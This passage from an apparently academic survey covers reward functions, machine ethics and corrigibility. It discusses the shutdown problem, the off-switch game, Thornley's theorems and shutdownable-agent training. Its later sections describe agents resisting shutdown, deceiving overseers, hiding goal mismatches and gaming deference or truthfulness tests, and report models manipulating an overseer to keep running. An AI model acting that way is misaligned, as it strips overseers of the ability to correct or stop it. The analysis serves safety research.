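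This is good evidence that people's categories don't simply follow from their current rewards. It is weaker evidence that the categories are values, since nobody would say that French speakers care more about turning corners. Masha's question might just be a habit. But either way, how an agent divides up its options matters to a designer. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who always chooses whatever he thinks is best for birds. He sorts windows into single-pane and double-pane, although visible coatings do more to protect birds. Giving Hamza a stronger reward for helping birds would not change which windows he buys.

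De Font-Reaulx (2026) presented *Evidentialism about Reward* at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* in May 2026. The paper argues that standard theory requires reward to be both a simple signal that the brain can learn from and what the person is ultimately trying to get, but that in people these are different things.

If reward consists of innate signals from things like food, sex and injury, people pursue love and science only as a means to more of those signals. The best life would be one spent pressing a button that produced the signal directly, which researchers call wireheading. If reward instead consists of achieving the goals people acquire, such as seeing their children flourish, we need to explain how people acquire those goals, since learning a new goal seems to require an earlier one to learn from.

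De Font-Reaulx's solution is that reward signals are evidence about value. The brain uses light on the retina as evidence of how far away a tree is. Likewise, the pleasure of eating a doughnut is evidence that the doughnut is good, and reading that it contains 600 calories can lower the brain's estimate of how good it is. On this view, pressing the button would be a mistake because it produces misleading evidence.

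In the mathematical version, an unknown quantity θ determines how good each outcome is, and the agent estimates it from reward signals. A standard learning algorithm can converge on the correct values if the signals are right on average, but more experience won't fix the problem if they are biased. For example, if healthy eating is what matters but the signal tracks sugar, an agent that learns only from this signal will keep overrating sweets however many it eats. The designer of such an agent would have to specify what the signals are evidence of and how far to trust them, and these choices are free parameters too.

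De Font-Reaulx calls the quantity the mind estimates "basic value", but doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. He imagines Kurt, who organizes his whole life around holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by what he takes to be holy, even if nothing is holy.

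## Can a reward function say what is right, and why?

Kurt's devotion to what he takes to be holy does not guarantee that he does right. Someone who wants a machine to do right could try putting the right answer into the reward and letting the machine find out what it is. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, assume a single "true" ethical utility function, which the agent should maximize but cannot see. The function is a hidden part of the world, and the agent learns about it from clues. A decision problem with hidden parts is called a partially observable MDP.

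### Cake or Death

Their simplest example comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical and then act on the answer. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else earns 0.

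| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake without asking | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill without asking | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask first | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the agent behaves sensibly, because it asks. Asking would still be the best choice if any other positive numbers replaced 1 and 3, as long as asking carries no penalty and the answer is always correct.

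This improves on a design that Armstrong had criticized in *Cake, or death!*. The agent in that design changes its values when its programmer answers its question, but rates its future actions by its current values. It currently values each cake and each death at 0.5. If it asks, it will end up either baking one cake or killing three people, which is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it can kill three people for 1.5, so it has an incentive not to ask. The agent in the 2016 version has no such incentive, because its objective stays fixed and only its estimate of that objective changes. Few people would have spotted the fault if the design had been stated only as an instruction to learn what is right and do it.

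But the sensible result depends on a companion who knows the true morality. Suppose a companion who is right only 70% of the time says "cake". Baking is now worth 0.7 and killing 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, so the agent kills three people after being told to bake. Abel and colleagues leave open who should teach such an agent and what it should do when its teachers disagree. They also leave out discounting, although asking takes a time step. With a discount factor γ, asking first is worth 2γ, and an agent with γ below 0.75 kills without asking.

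The ranking of killing above baking depends on a scale that nobody has justified. In Armstrong's version, a cake is worth one point under one morality and a death is worth one point under the other, which is where the 3 comes from. If a death were worth a fifth of a point instead, killing unasked would be worth 0.3 and baking would rank above it, even though neither morality's judgments would have changed. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, explain that if rival theories share a scale, a designer can weight each theory's rewards by its probability and add them up, but that it is often unclear how to construct such a scale. They propose algorithms for balancing theories that don't share one.

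The zeros in the table are a bigger problem. If baking is the ethical option, killing three people still scores 0, no worse than asking a question. If killing them scored −100 in that case, the expected value of killing without asking first would be −48.5. Abel and colleagues say that their kind of agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical, because it avoids ways of learning that lower its reward. That is reassuring only if someone has already given harming people a large penalty in the reward function, and Cake or Death includes no such penalty.

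### Degrees and reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik examine reward functions using metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies what concepts like "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across morality, self-interest and other domains. They argue that goodness comes in degrees, since one act can be a little better than another, but that each act is either right or wrong. Rewards also come in degrees, so a reward can represent how good an act is in some respect, but not that it is right. Rightness enters the system only through maximization, where an act counts as right if it belongs to the best policy.

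This puts the line between right and wrong in an odd place. Suppose a care robot can bring a patient her dinner hot, bring it lukewarm, or throw it at her, and these acts score 8, 7.9 and −50. Only bringing it hot is right, so bringing it lukewarm is wrong, and so is throwing it. The scores show that throwing it is much worse than bringing it lukewarm, but they don't show where acts stop being slightly worse and become forbidden.

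Most people also think that some good acts are optional. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache. Keeping the aspirin relieves more pain, so a maximizer has to keep it, yet surely you may give it away. One remedy is to rank acts twice, by how good they are overall and by how good they are for everyone but you, and to forbid an act only if some alternative beats it in both rankings. This permits both options. Allowing people to favour themselves as well takes a further adjustment. One theory counts the agent's own welfare ten times over, though the number ten is a free parameter. With a single reward function, keeping and giving are both allowed only if they tie exactly, and the slightest extra relief for either person makes one of them compulsory.

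Knoks and Slavkovik's other complaint concerns reasons. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but on the way you see a drowning child. You should save the child, but your promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it helps explain why you feel you should apologize afterwards. Suppose a reward function gives 100 for the rescue and −5 for breaking the promise, for a total of 95. A rescue that breaks no promise but ruins your coat, also at −5, gets the same total, so the total doesn't show whether you have a reason to apologize.

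Knoks and Slavkovik note that an act usually has several reasons for and against it, and that promises and harms seem to be different kinds of things, whereas numbers can always be added up. They also object that an agent trained in the standard way can justify its decision only by saying that it maximized the reward.

A designer who wrote down the +100 and the −5 separately could partly answer this by having the program print both along with the total. That would at least show what the designer considered relevant, but it isn't possible with a reward model that gives only a single opaque score. Even the labels don't explain why a broken promise should count against an act at all. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that two people can agree that the child's danger is a reason to act while one appeals to bad consequences and the other to human dignity.

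### Pac-Man and the ranked values

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to a 2019 study in which Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues tried to teach Pac-Man to stop eating ghosts. The game awards 10 points for a dot and 200 for eating a frightened ghost. One policy maximizes the score. For a second policy, the program infers a reward function that would explain demonstrations of the desired behaviour, then trains on it. Another component selects one of the two policies at each moment, and the researchers could adjust one setting to make Pac-Man either spare the ghosts or collect more points. The learned reward for eating a ghost was about −0.97, lower than any other.

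Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling any of this behaviour moral. The learned reward mixes the penalty for eating ghosts with rewards for playing the game, so no reward function in the system represents morality alone. This conclusion seems too strict about the behaviour. Anyone who thinks eating ghosts is wrong can judge Pac-Man by counting the ghosts it eats, just as the gridworld experimenters scored agents with a function that the agents had no access to. The conclusion is more convincing about what the system represents. The demonstrators may have spared the ghosts out of pity or because somebody told them to, and −0.97 is consistent with either explanation.

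Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the approach of Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose agents have a separate reward for each value and rank the values lexicographically, so lower ones only break ties. This can keep different moral reasons separate. But the ranking is the same in every situation, and Knoks and Slavkovik object that the importance of reasons varies. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet for dinner, yet if children's welfare always came before promises, a doctor would have to break a patient's confidence to spare a child a moment's boredom.

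The list of values also includes "achievement", meaning success at the agent's own task, which can rank anywhere but first. A sales robot that ranked safety first, achievement second and honesty third would never endanger a customer, but it would lie whenever that helped it make a sale. Knoks and Slavkovik would put achievement last, since they think it belongs to self-interest and not to morality.

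### Killing one to save five

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) openly take a consequentialist stance and report that it is by far the most common in work on agents that reason about values. They give each value its own reward and combine the rewards in a weighted sum.

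This approach handles the following case badly. Gangsters will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people think you must not do it. If a reward function gives −1 for each killing, then killing the sixth person scores −1 and refusing scores −5. Making the penalty harsher doesn't help. At −1 million per killing, the scores are −1 million and −5 million, so a harsher penalty only widens the gap in favour of killing the sixth person.

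The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought that rights are side constraints, which limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of having fewer rights violated. *Nozick on Rights*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains that for Nozick the only constraint here forbids you to kill. It doesn't require you to stop other people from killing, so you have no duty to protect the five that could conflict with your duty not to kill.

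A designer could penalize only the killings the agent itself commits. An agent that refuses the gangsters then scores 0. But suppose a robot has mistakenly sent out five drones, each of which will kill someone, and can stop them only by killing a bystander. The robot would be the killer either way, so the reward again favours killing one person to avoid killing five. Someone who treats the constraint against killing as strict would say the robot still may not kill the bystander.

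Forbidding certain actions and letting the agent maximize its reward with the rest seems closer to Nozick's idea. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a reward for the agent's mission, such as getting quickly from A to B, and write the constraints in deontic logic, a formal language for duties and permissions. But in the logic they chose, an agent's duty is itself derived from maximizing a value, so they describe their agent as maximizing two value functions, one of which is implicit.

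Strict prohibitions are also hard to apply to risk. Every drive to the shops carries a small chance of killing someone. If the prohibition rules out any such chance, it forbids driving altogether, and if it doesn't, somebody has to decide how large a chance is acceptable.

### Turning duties into rankings

Moral philosophers have long attempted their own version of the conversion that reward designers attempt. They "consequentialize" a theory of duty by finding a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the best outcome always gives the same verdicts as the theory. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method, which is to take whatever features of an action are relevant under the theory and build them "into the consequences". If a theory requires people to keep their promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the theory allows no exceptions,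 a broken promise becomes worse than any amount of anything else. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that every plausible theory can be treated in this way.

Nozick's constraint seems to need a different ranking for each person. You rank the outcome in which the gangsters kill five people above the one in which you kill one, while a bystander may rank them the other way round. Defenders of such rankings say that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Dreier goes further and suggests that a theory of duty and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in different notation.

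Brown denies that the recipe always works. He takes consequentialism to mean that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right exactly when its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. Three sorts of theory then resist conversion:

- Some theories give different people different aims, as Nozick's does, so no one ranking serves everybody.
- Some theories allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong, but a complete ranking of a finite set of options always has a best one.
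- Some theories say that good enough is right. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the best available welfare. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. When 60 replaces 120, the threshold falls to 80 and both are right. No ranking puts 80 below 100 in one case and level with it in the other.

A designer can accommodate different aims by giving every robot its own reward function. Dilemmas are harder to accommodate, because any finite MDP has a best policy, so maximizing a reward can never yield the verdict that the agent was bound to do wrong. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* describes at least five ways for a consequentialist to accommodate dilemmas. One idea in this debate is to rank the options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that something beats each of them. Rewards can't reproduce this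 ranking, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. The good-enough theory is also hard to express as a reward, since an option's score would have to depend on what else was available.

### Do matching verdicts preserve the reasons?

Schroeder (2017) says in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that the more important question is whether we should consequentialize a theory, assuming we can. One reason for doubt is that the same method works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism by starting from the Kantian view that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, then assuming that an act shows this respect exactly when it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The new theory has the same verdict as utilitarianism on every act, but a Kantian explanation for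 it. So even a complete and accurate list of verdicts isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

People who agree about which acts are right, but for different reasons, can also come to disagree when their other beliefs change. Suppose Mary thinks that an act is right if God wills it, and that God wills whatever produces the most pleasure. She agrees with the utilitarian about every case. If she became convinced that God wills torture, she would have to call torture right, but the utilitarian wouldn't.

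Some critics think that consequentializing gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross held that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, not the other way round. Christopher Howard objected in 2021 that the reason not to kill the sixth person lies in that person's value, whereas a ranking relative to the agent seems to base it on a self-indulgent wish for clean hands. The encyclopedia gives a good reply on behalf of the consequentializers. The victim's value may be why you ought to rank the outcome in which you don't kill her higher, and that ranking may in turn make killing her wrong.

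A reward function contains only the conclusion of a moral argument, without the reasons a philosopher could give for it. For example, a penalty of 1 for killing is equally compatible with respect for the victim, a wish to remain morally blameless, and fear of the police.

Leaving out the reason for a duty would make no difference to what the agent did if the reward matched the duty in every possible case, but designers can't check every case. Suppose a hospital robot loses a point for opening a patient's letters. One day a patient is unconscious, and an unopened letter may contain the phone number of her only relative. The penalty is the same whether the rule exists to protect her from prying or to protect the hospital from lawsuits, but what the robot should do may depend on which it is. There may be a case for opening the letter if the rule protects her privacy, whereas the robot should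 probably consult a lawyer if the rule protects the hospital.

The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own theory of duty to find out what it implies when people are uncertain of the facts. Converting the theory into a ranking lets him apply decision theory. He does not expect the ranking to explain anything, and keeps the original theory for the reasons. But somebody has to settle the verdicts before the theory can be converted, as with the reward that gives +1 for following the right policy.

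### Building the reasons in

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) tries to give an agent reasons as well as rewards. The agent is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may be in its way, and people sometimes fall into the river and drown unless it rescues them. The robot has default rules, each of which holds unless a rule with higher priority overrides it. Under one rule, a person in the water gives the robot a duty to rescue them, and under another, a person on the bridge gives it a duty not to push anyone off.

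The robot learns these rules from a "moral judge". If it passes a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue them, and the robot adds this as a rule. Separate parts of the program enforce the duties. One can block any move that would push somebody off the bridge, and another learns by reinforcement how to rescue people. The robot still learns how to do things from rewards, but the rules determine when it has a duty, and each duty comes with a fact the robot can cite.

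In simulated bridge worlds, Dargasz's prototype learned its rules from feedback and acted on them. The judge giving the feedback was a program with fixed rules, so the tests show that the robot can learn a consistent set of reasons, but not whether a group of people could supply one. The judge also determines which rules take priority. Dargasz says that a robot that has learned to put rescue first, and therefore pushes one person off the bridge to save another, is arguably reasoning soundly. Nozick would be unlikely to agree, and the design makes this disagreement easy to find because it is visible in the order of two rules rather than hidden in a total.

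Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that rules fail in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations, and that a single reward hides trade-offs between values and encourages agents to game it. They want designers to aim for virtues, meaning habits such as honesty that persist when incentives or companions change. A useful test would be to train an agent to be honest, then start rewarding it for lying and see whether it stays honest.

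Their paper is a plan for research and reports no new experiments. One method it recommends, from earlier work, starts with a template policy that represents a virtue. The agent then maximizes

E[R] − λL

where R is its ordinary reward, L measures how far its choices depart from the template, and λ determines how much this matters. In a simulation inspired by the game *Papers, Please*, a larger λ made the agent choose the honest action more often.

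This may fall short of a virtue, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent can either lie or tell the truth, each lie earns 1, and the template is honest 90% of the time. If L is the squared difference between the agent's rate of honesty and the template's, then with λ = 5 the best policy is to be honest 80% of the time. If each lie earns 10, the best policy is to lie every time. λ determines how large the reward for lying must be before the agent always lies. Ghasemi and Crowley wonder whether methods like theirs can avoid "ultimately reducing all ethical guidance back into a single scalar reward". This method doesn't avoid it, since E[R] − λL is one number.

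### A car that learned from two people

If nobody can write down the right reward, a designer can use human feedback instead. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with 200 imaginary traffic emergencies in which braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing, and scored the car's choices against two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was whichever action hit the fewest pedestrians, which meant staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course.

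The human feedback came from two people recruited from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories. They trained a reward model by repeatedly choosing the more ethical of two outcomes. The model's output made up 70% of the car's reward, and a basic safety reward made up the rest. After two million training steps, the car gave the utilitarian answer in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained directly on a reward they had designed, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

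Mbrice and colleagues think the raters taught the car a different morality. In about half of the scenarios, the car chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had liked, over the utilitarian answer. They connect the result with omission bias, people's tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. They conclude that this kind of training instils the ethics people live by rather than philosophers' definitions of ethics.

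The experiment is too small to support that conclusion, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that its results apply only to these two raters. The car trained on their feedback may have learned very little even about their morality. It never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, although left was the utilitarian answer in half of them. A taste for self-sacrifice or a dislike of intervening wouldn't explain this unless the scenarios happened to put the heroic options on the right. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental features of the raters' choices.

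The utilitarian standard is questionable too. It counts only pedestrians, but Bentham and Mill would have counted the passengers too. If the raters cared about everyone in the scene, some of the answers treated as mistakes might have followed utilitarianism more closely than the official ones.

The Kantian half of the experiment went perfectly, but Mbrice and colleagues are careful not to draw conclusions from it. They included it to check that the training worked. The Kantian answer was "stay on course" in all 200 scenarios, so a car could match every verdict without detecting whether anyone was in the road.

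## What happens to deference when corrigibility becomes an objective?

A car that has learned the wrong lesson from its raters does less harm if people can stop it and correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They require at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
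- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

Ideally they wanted a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but they thought that nobody was close to formalizing this.

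Reward maximization works against corrigibility. An agent usually collects more reward if it keeps running with its current goal. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it has a reason to stop them from correcting it, because the correction scores badly by its current goal. It may also do better by hiding the mismatch than by reporting it.

Penalties don't easily make an agent deferential. If a designer penalizes deception, the agent has a reason to search for ways of misleading people that fall outside the designer's definition. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil, which nobody would do. Making the agent unsure of its goal has problems too. An agent that has to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whatever that involves, might investigate whether opiates or stimulants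 work better. It would then resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

### From correction to a button

Soares and colleagues made the problem small enough for proofs by imagining an agent with a shutdown button and writing down five narrower conditions. The agent's objective should make it shut down when someone presses the button. It should give the agent no reason to prevent the press and no reason to cause it. Any agents it creates should also obey shutdown commands, and the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal. These conditions no longer cover changing the agent's goals, repairing safety measures, or honesty about anything except the button. Soares and colleagues said they meant the button as a small model for starting to understand corrigibility, and did not expect to attach such buttons to real agents.

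Even the small problem turned out to be hard. Suppose an agent expects to earn a reward of 10 from its normal work, and the designer gives it a reward of s for shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button. If s is 4, the agent is better off when nobody presses the button, so it will give up some reward to deceive people or stop them from reaching it. If s is 15, the agent is better off when somebody presses it, and might behave alarmingly to make that happen. Only s = 10 removes both incentives, but the agent is then indifferent to the button, so it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all five conditions.

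### The off-switch game

A robot might have a positive reason to let people stop it if it thought they knew something it didn't. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility but isn't sure what that is. Being off has a utility of 0.

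Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth 2 to the human with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1.

- acting at once: 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5
- waiting for a human who always judges correctly: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human who never errs, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, because the human stops the robot only when the plan would do harm.

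Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. She lets a good plan through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 3 × e = 1.8 − 2.1e

This is more than 1.5 only if e is below 1/7, or about 14%. If the robot becomes 99% sure that its plan is good, the limit falls to 1/67, or about 1.5%. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, people err less often when more is at stake, but the robot must still weigh its own uncertainty against the human's mistakes.

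The game explains some things well. If the chance of the switch going off didn't depend on the plan's value, as with a lightning strike, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch enabled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a self-driving car shouldn't show an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. The formula gives the same result, because e is high for toddlers.

But deference in this game is only trust in the human's information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say as much when they trace the incentive to defer to the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants and to the human's skill in choosing it. A patient can refuse an operation even if her surgeon has good reason to think that patients like her choose wrongly one time in five. The surgeon has to stop because the patient has authority over the decision, which is the right to be obeyed even when she may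 be mistaken. The model leaves out this authority. A robot surgeon with the numbers above would operate, since one in five is more than one in seven. It would also give more say to a stranger who guessed the patient's wishes with an error rate of 5% than to the patient herself.

A designer could restore some of this deference by penalizing the robot for overriding the human, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a possible extension. A penalty of 0.3 would double the error rate the robot tolerates, to 2/7. The robot would then defer to this patient, but not to one who chooses wrongly a third of the time, even though both have the same right to refuse.

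Other critics doubt that the robot will wait even on the game's own terms. Ryan Carey objected in "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018) that the result holds only if the programmers made no mistake about which goals are possible. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory that includes the game.) Suppose a programmer leaves out the possibility that the plan is worth −3. The robot is then certain that the plan is worth 2. Acting gives 2 and waiting gives 2 − 2e, so the robot overrides anybody who ever errs. People need the switch most when the programmers have made a mistake, but such a mistake can remove the robot's reason to respect it. Carey therefore wanted shutdown to depend on something like one small module that people can verify, rather than on the robot's whole set of beliefs and goals being right.

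In "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two further reasons why the robot might not defer. First, it might not value learning. The proof that it will defer resembles a theorem that free information never hurts someone who maximizes expected utility, but some theories of rational caution allow an agent to turn free information down. Second, even if the robot values learning, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer, since a human may leave it running because she approves of its plan or because she has misunderstood it.

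### A button with no request

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley notes in a footnote that these requirements leave out repairing the button, accepting changes to the agent's design, and making sure that new agents do the same.

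The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Suppose these choices make the chance of a press 50%, 10% and 90%. If the agent expects a reward of 10 from staying on and 0 from shutting down, the choices have expected rewards of 5, 9 and 1, so it tries to prevent people from pressing the button.

Thornley's First Theorem extends this to agents that need not maximize a reward. An agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its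 own sake.

Two more theorems show that agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to control the button later. Suppose an agent can raise its chance of staying on by 40 percentage points, and staying on will bring it a reward of 10 at the next step. The increase is worth 4γ now, where γ is the agent's discount factor. The agent will therefore give up a reward of 3 for it if γ is above 0.75. A designer might want a high γ for ordinary reasons, such as getting the agent to finish long projects.

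Thornley offers the theorems as a guide to solutions. Anyone who wants to be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button has to make it violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions. Formalizing the problem helps here because it turns a general worry into a list of assumptions that people can work through.

Thorstad replied in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026) that Thornley's theorem describes agents that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat something foul he has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, and also prefers dropping it if asked. Thornley's theorem concerns only the first kind of preference.

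Thorstad adds a step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. It also means that tampering with the button would go against somebody's expressed wishes. An agent that cared about those wishes would no longer satisfy the assumption that tampering doesn't matter in itself. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show how hard it would be to build agents that stop when people warn them of a catastrophe.

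Thorstad is right that Thornley's model leaves out requests, which are what people ordinarily defer to. The model has only a button with some probability of being pressed. But in Thorstad's version, the request comes before the agent has a chance to tamper with the button. If a robot instead cuts the button's wire on Monday, it disobeys nobody, and the button no longer works when somebody asks the robot to stop on Tuesday. To rule this out, Thorstad has to assume that the robot already cares what people would want before they say so. The argument that a request is evidence of danger is the same as the off-switch game's argument, and it is weak in the same way if the robot thinks people often panic over nothing.

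### Learning to choose at random

Thornley wants to give up completeness, the axiom that Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist puts in doubt. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories that last the same time before shutdown. Such an agent prefers more coins to fewer when both trajectories last two minutes, but has no preference between a two-minute trajectory and a five-minute one, which here means that it chooses between them at random.

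Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave in this way. In each of their gridworlds, the agent collects coins until it shuts down, and a button delays the shutdown. The agent plays the same gridworld 32 times but can't remember its earlier runs. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that chose the long run first and collects everything it can in its second run earns about 0.95 if that run is also long and 1.05 if it is short. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate on purpose, and the best it can do is choose each length half the time.

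Cullen and colleagues score the agents on Neutrality, which measures how evenly they spread their choices over the lengths, and on Usefulness. They define Usefulness as the expected fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. Thorstad uses a gridworld to show how far this is from the ordinary word. The run lasts two steps, and pressing the button adds three. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent does this half the time and otherwise settles for the coin it can reach in two steps. Suppose each coin is worth 1, and compare a version in which the extra steps lead to 1,000 coins:

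| | Ordinary agent | Neutral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average coins, one extra coin | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average coins, 1,000 extra coins | 1,001 | 501 |
| Usefulness in both versions | 1 | 1 |

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that paying tax is pointless because he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail. That argument leaves out how paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as Usefulness doesn't account for how pressing the button affects the number of coins the agent can reach.

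Cullen and colleagues concede that expected coins would be a better match for the ordinary idea. They rejected it because an agent that scored well on it would always press the button, which they want to avoid. They state this choice openly, but the word "Usefulness" can still mislead people who see only the headline results. In new gridworlds, their agents scored 11% or 18% higher on Usefulness than ordinary ones, depending on the learning algorithm. This means the agents came closer to the best possible run of whichever length they chose, but not necessarily that they collected more coins.

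Thornley argues that neutral agents could still be useful. Given some further conditions, such an agent will behave in an uncertain world as though it could not affect its chance of shutting down at any moment. A person who believed they could not affect their chance of dying at any moment could still do a job. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test whether agents of this kind are useful in the ordinary sense. Someone also has to decide what counts as shutdown. If a flat battery counts, the agent may not make a special effort to recharge.

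Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model and tested whether it would influence a human overseer to keep itself running. A fully neutral agent would never do this in the test, because influencing the overseer reduced what it could earn in a run of any given length. The trained model did it 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on an ordinary reward. A later version, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested larger models with options that affected when shutdown came. Training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. These are large improvements, but an assistant that manipulates its overseer almost half the time still falls short of what Soares and colleagues described in 2015.

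### Five ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts with a proof that no single reward function can meet all five button conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent gets a reward of 0 forever once it shuts down. It can also rewire itself so that every later reward is more than twice the best genuine one, and it gets a positive reward for some catastrophes because the designer has scored them wrongly. Staying on yields more reward than shutting down, and rewiring yields the most, so much of the result comes from the set-up. Soares and colleagues could at least adjust the reward for shutting down, whereas Nayebi fixes it at 0.

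Nayebi's alternative has five objectives, from the most to the least important:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a human's approval, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message the agent sends is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, a measure called attainable utility preservation.
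5. The ordinary task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating the safety objectives. But the agent still maximizes a single number, the weighted sum of its objectives, so this design differs from an ordinary reward only in what it rewards.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, and tells the truth, while doing the task as well as it can within those limits. The agent waits no matter how often the human errs. A robot surgeon built this way would ask the patient and accept her refusal even if it was sure she was wrong, so the design restores part of what was lost in the off-switch game.

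The objective encourages deference by rewarding an action labelled "wait", and someone has to decide what counts as waiting. A programming assistant could submit 10,000 lines of code for approval just before 5 p.m. on a Friday. It would have waited for a human, but she would have no real chance to judge the code.

The truth test has similar gaps. Suppose a supervisor smells smoke and reaches for the switch. The robot tells her that someone tested the fire alarm this morning. If someone did, the message counts as truthful, even if the robot sent it to stop her from pressing the switch. Saying nothing about the fire would also count as truthful. An honest mistake scores the same as a lie, because the test compares messages with the actual state of the world, which the agent can't fully see. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that didn't manipulate people, but the test checks only whether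 the agent's statements are true.

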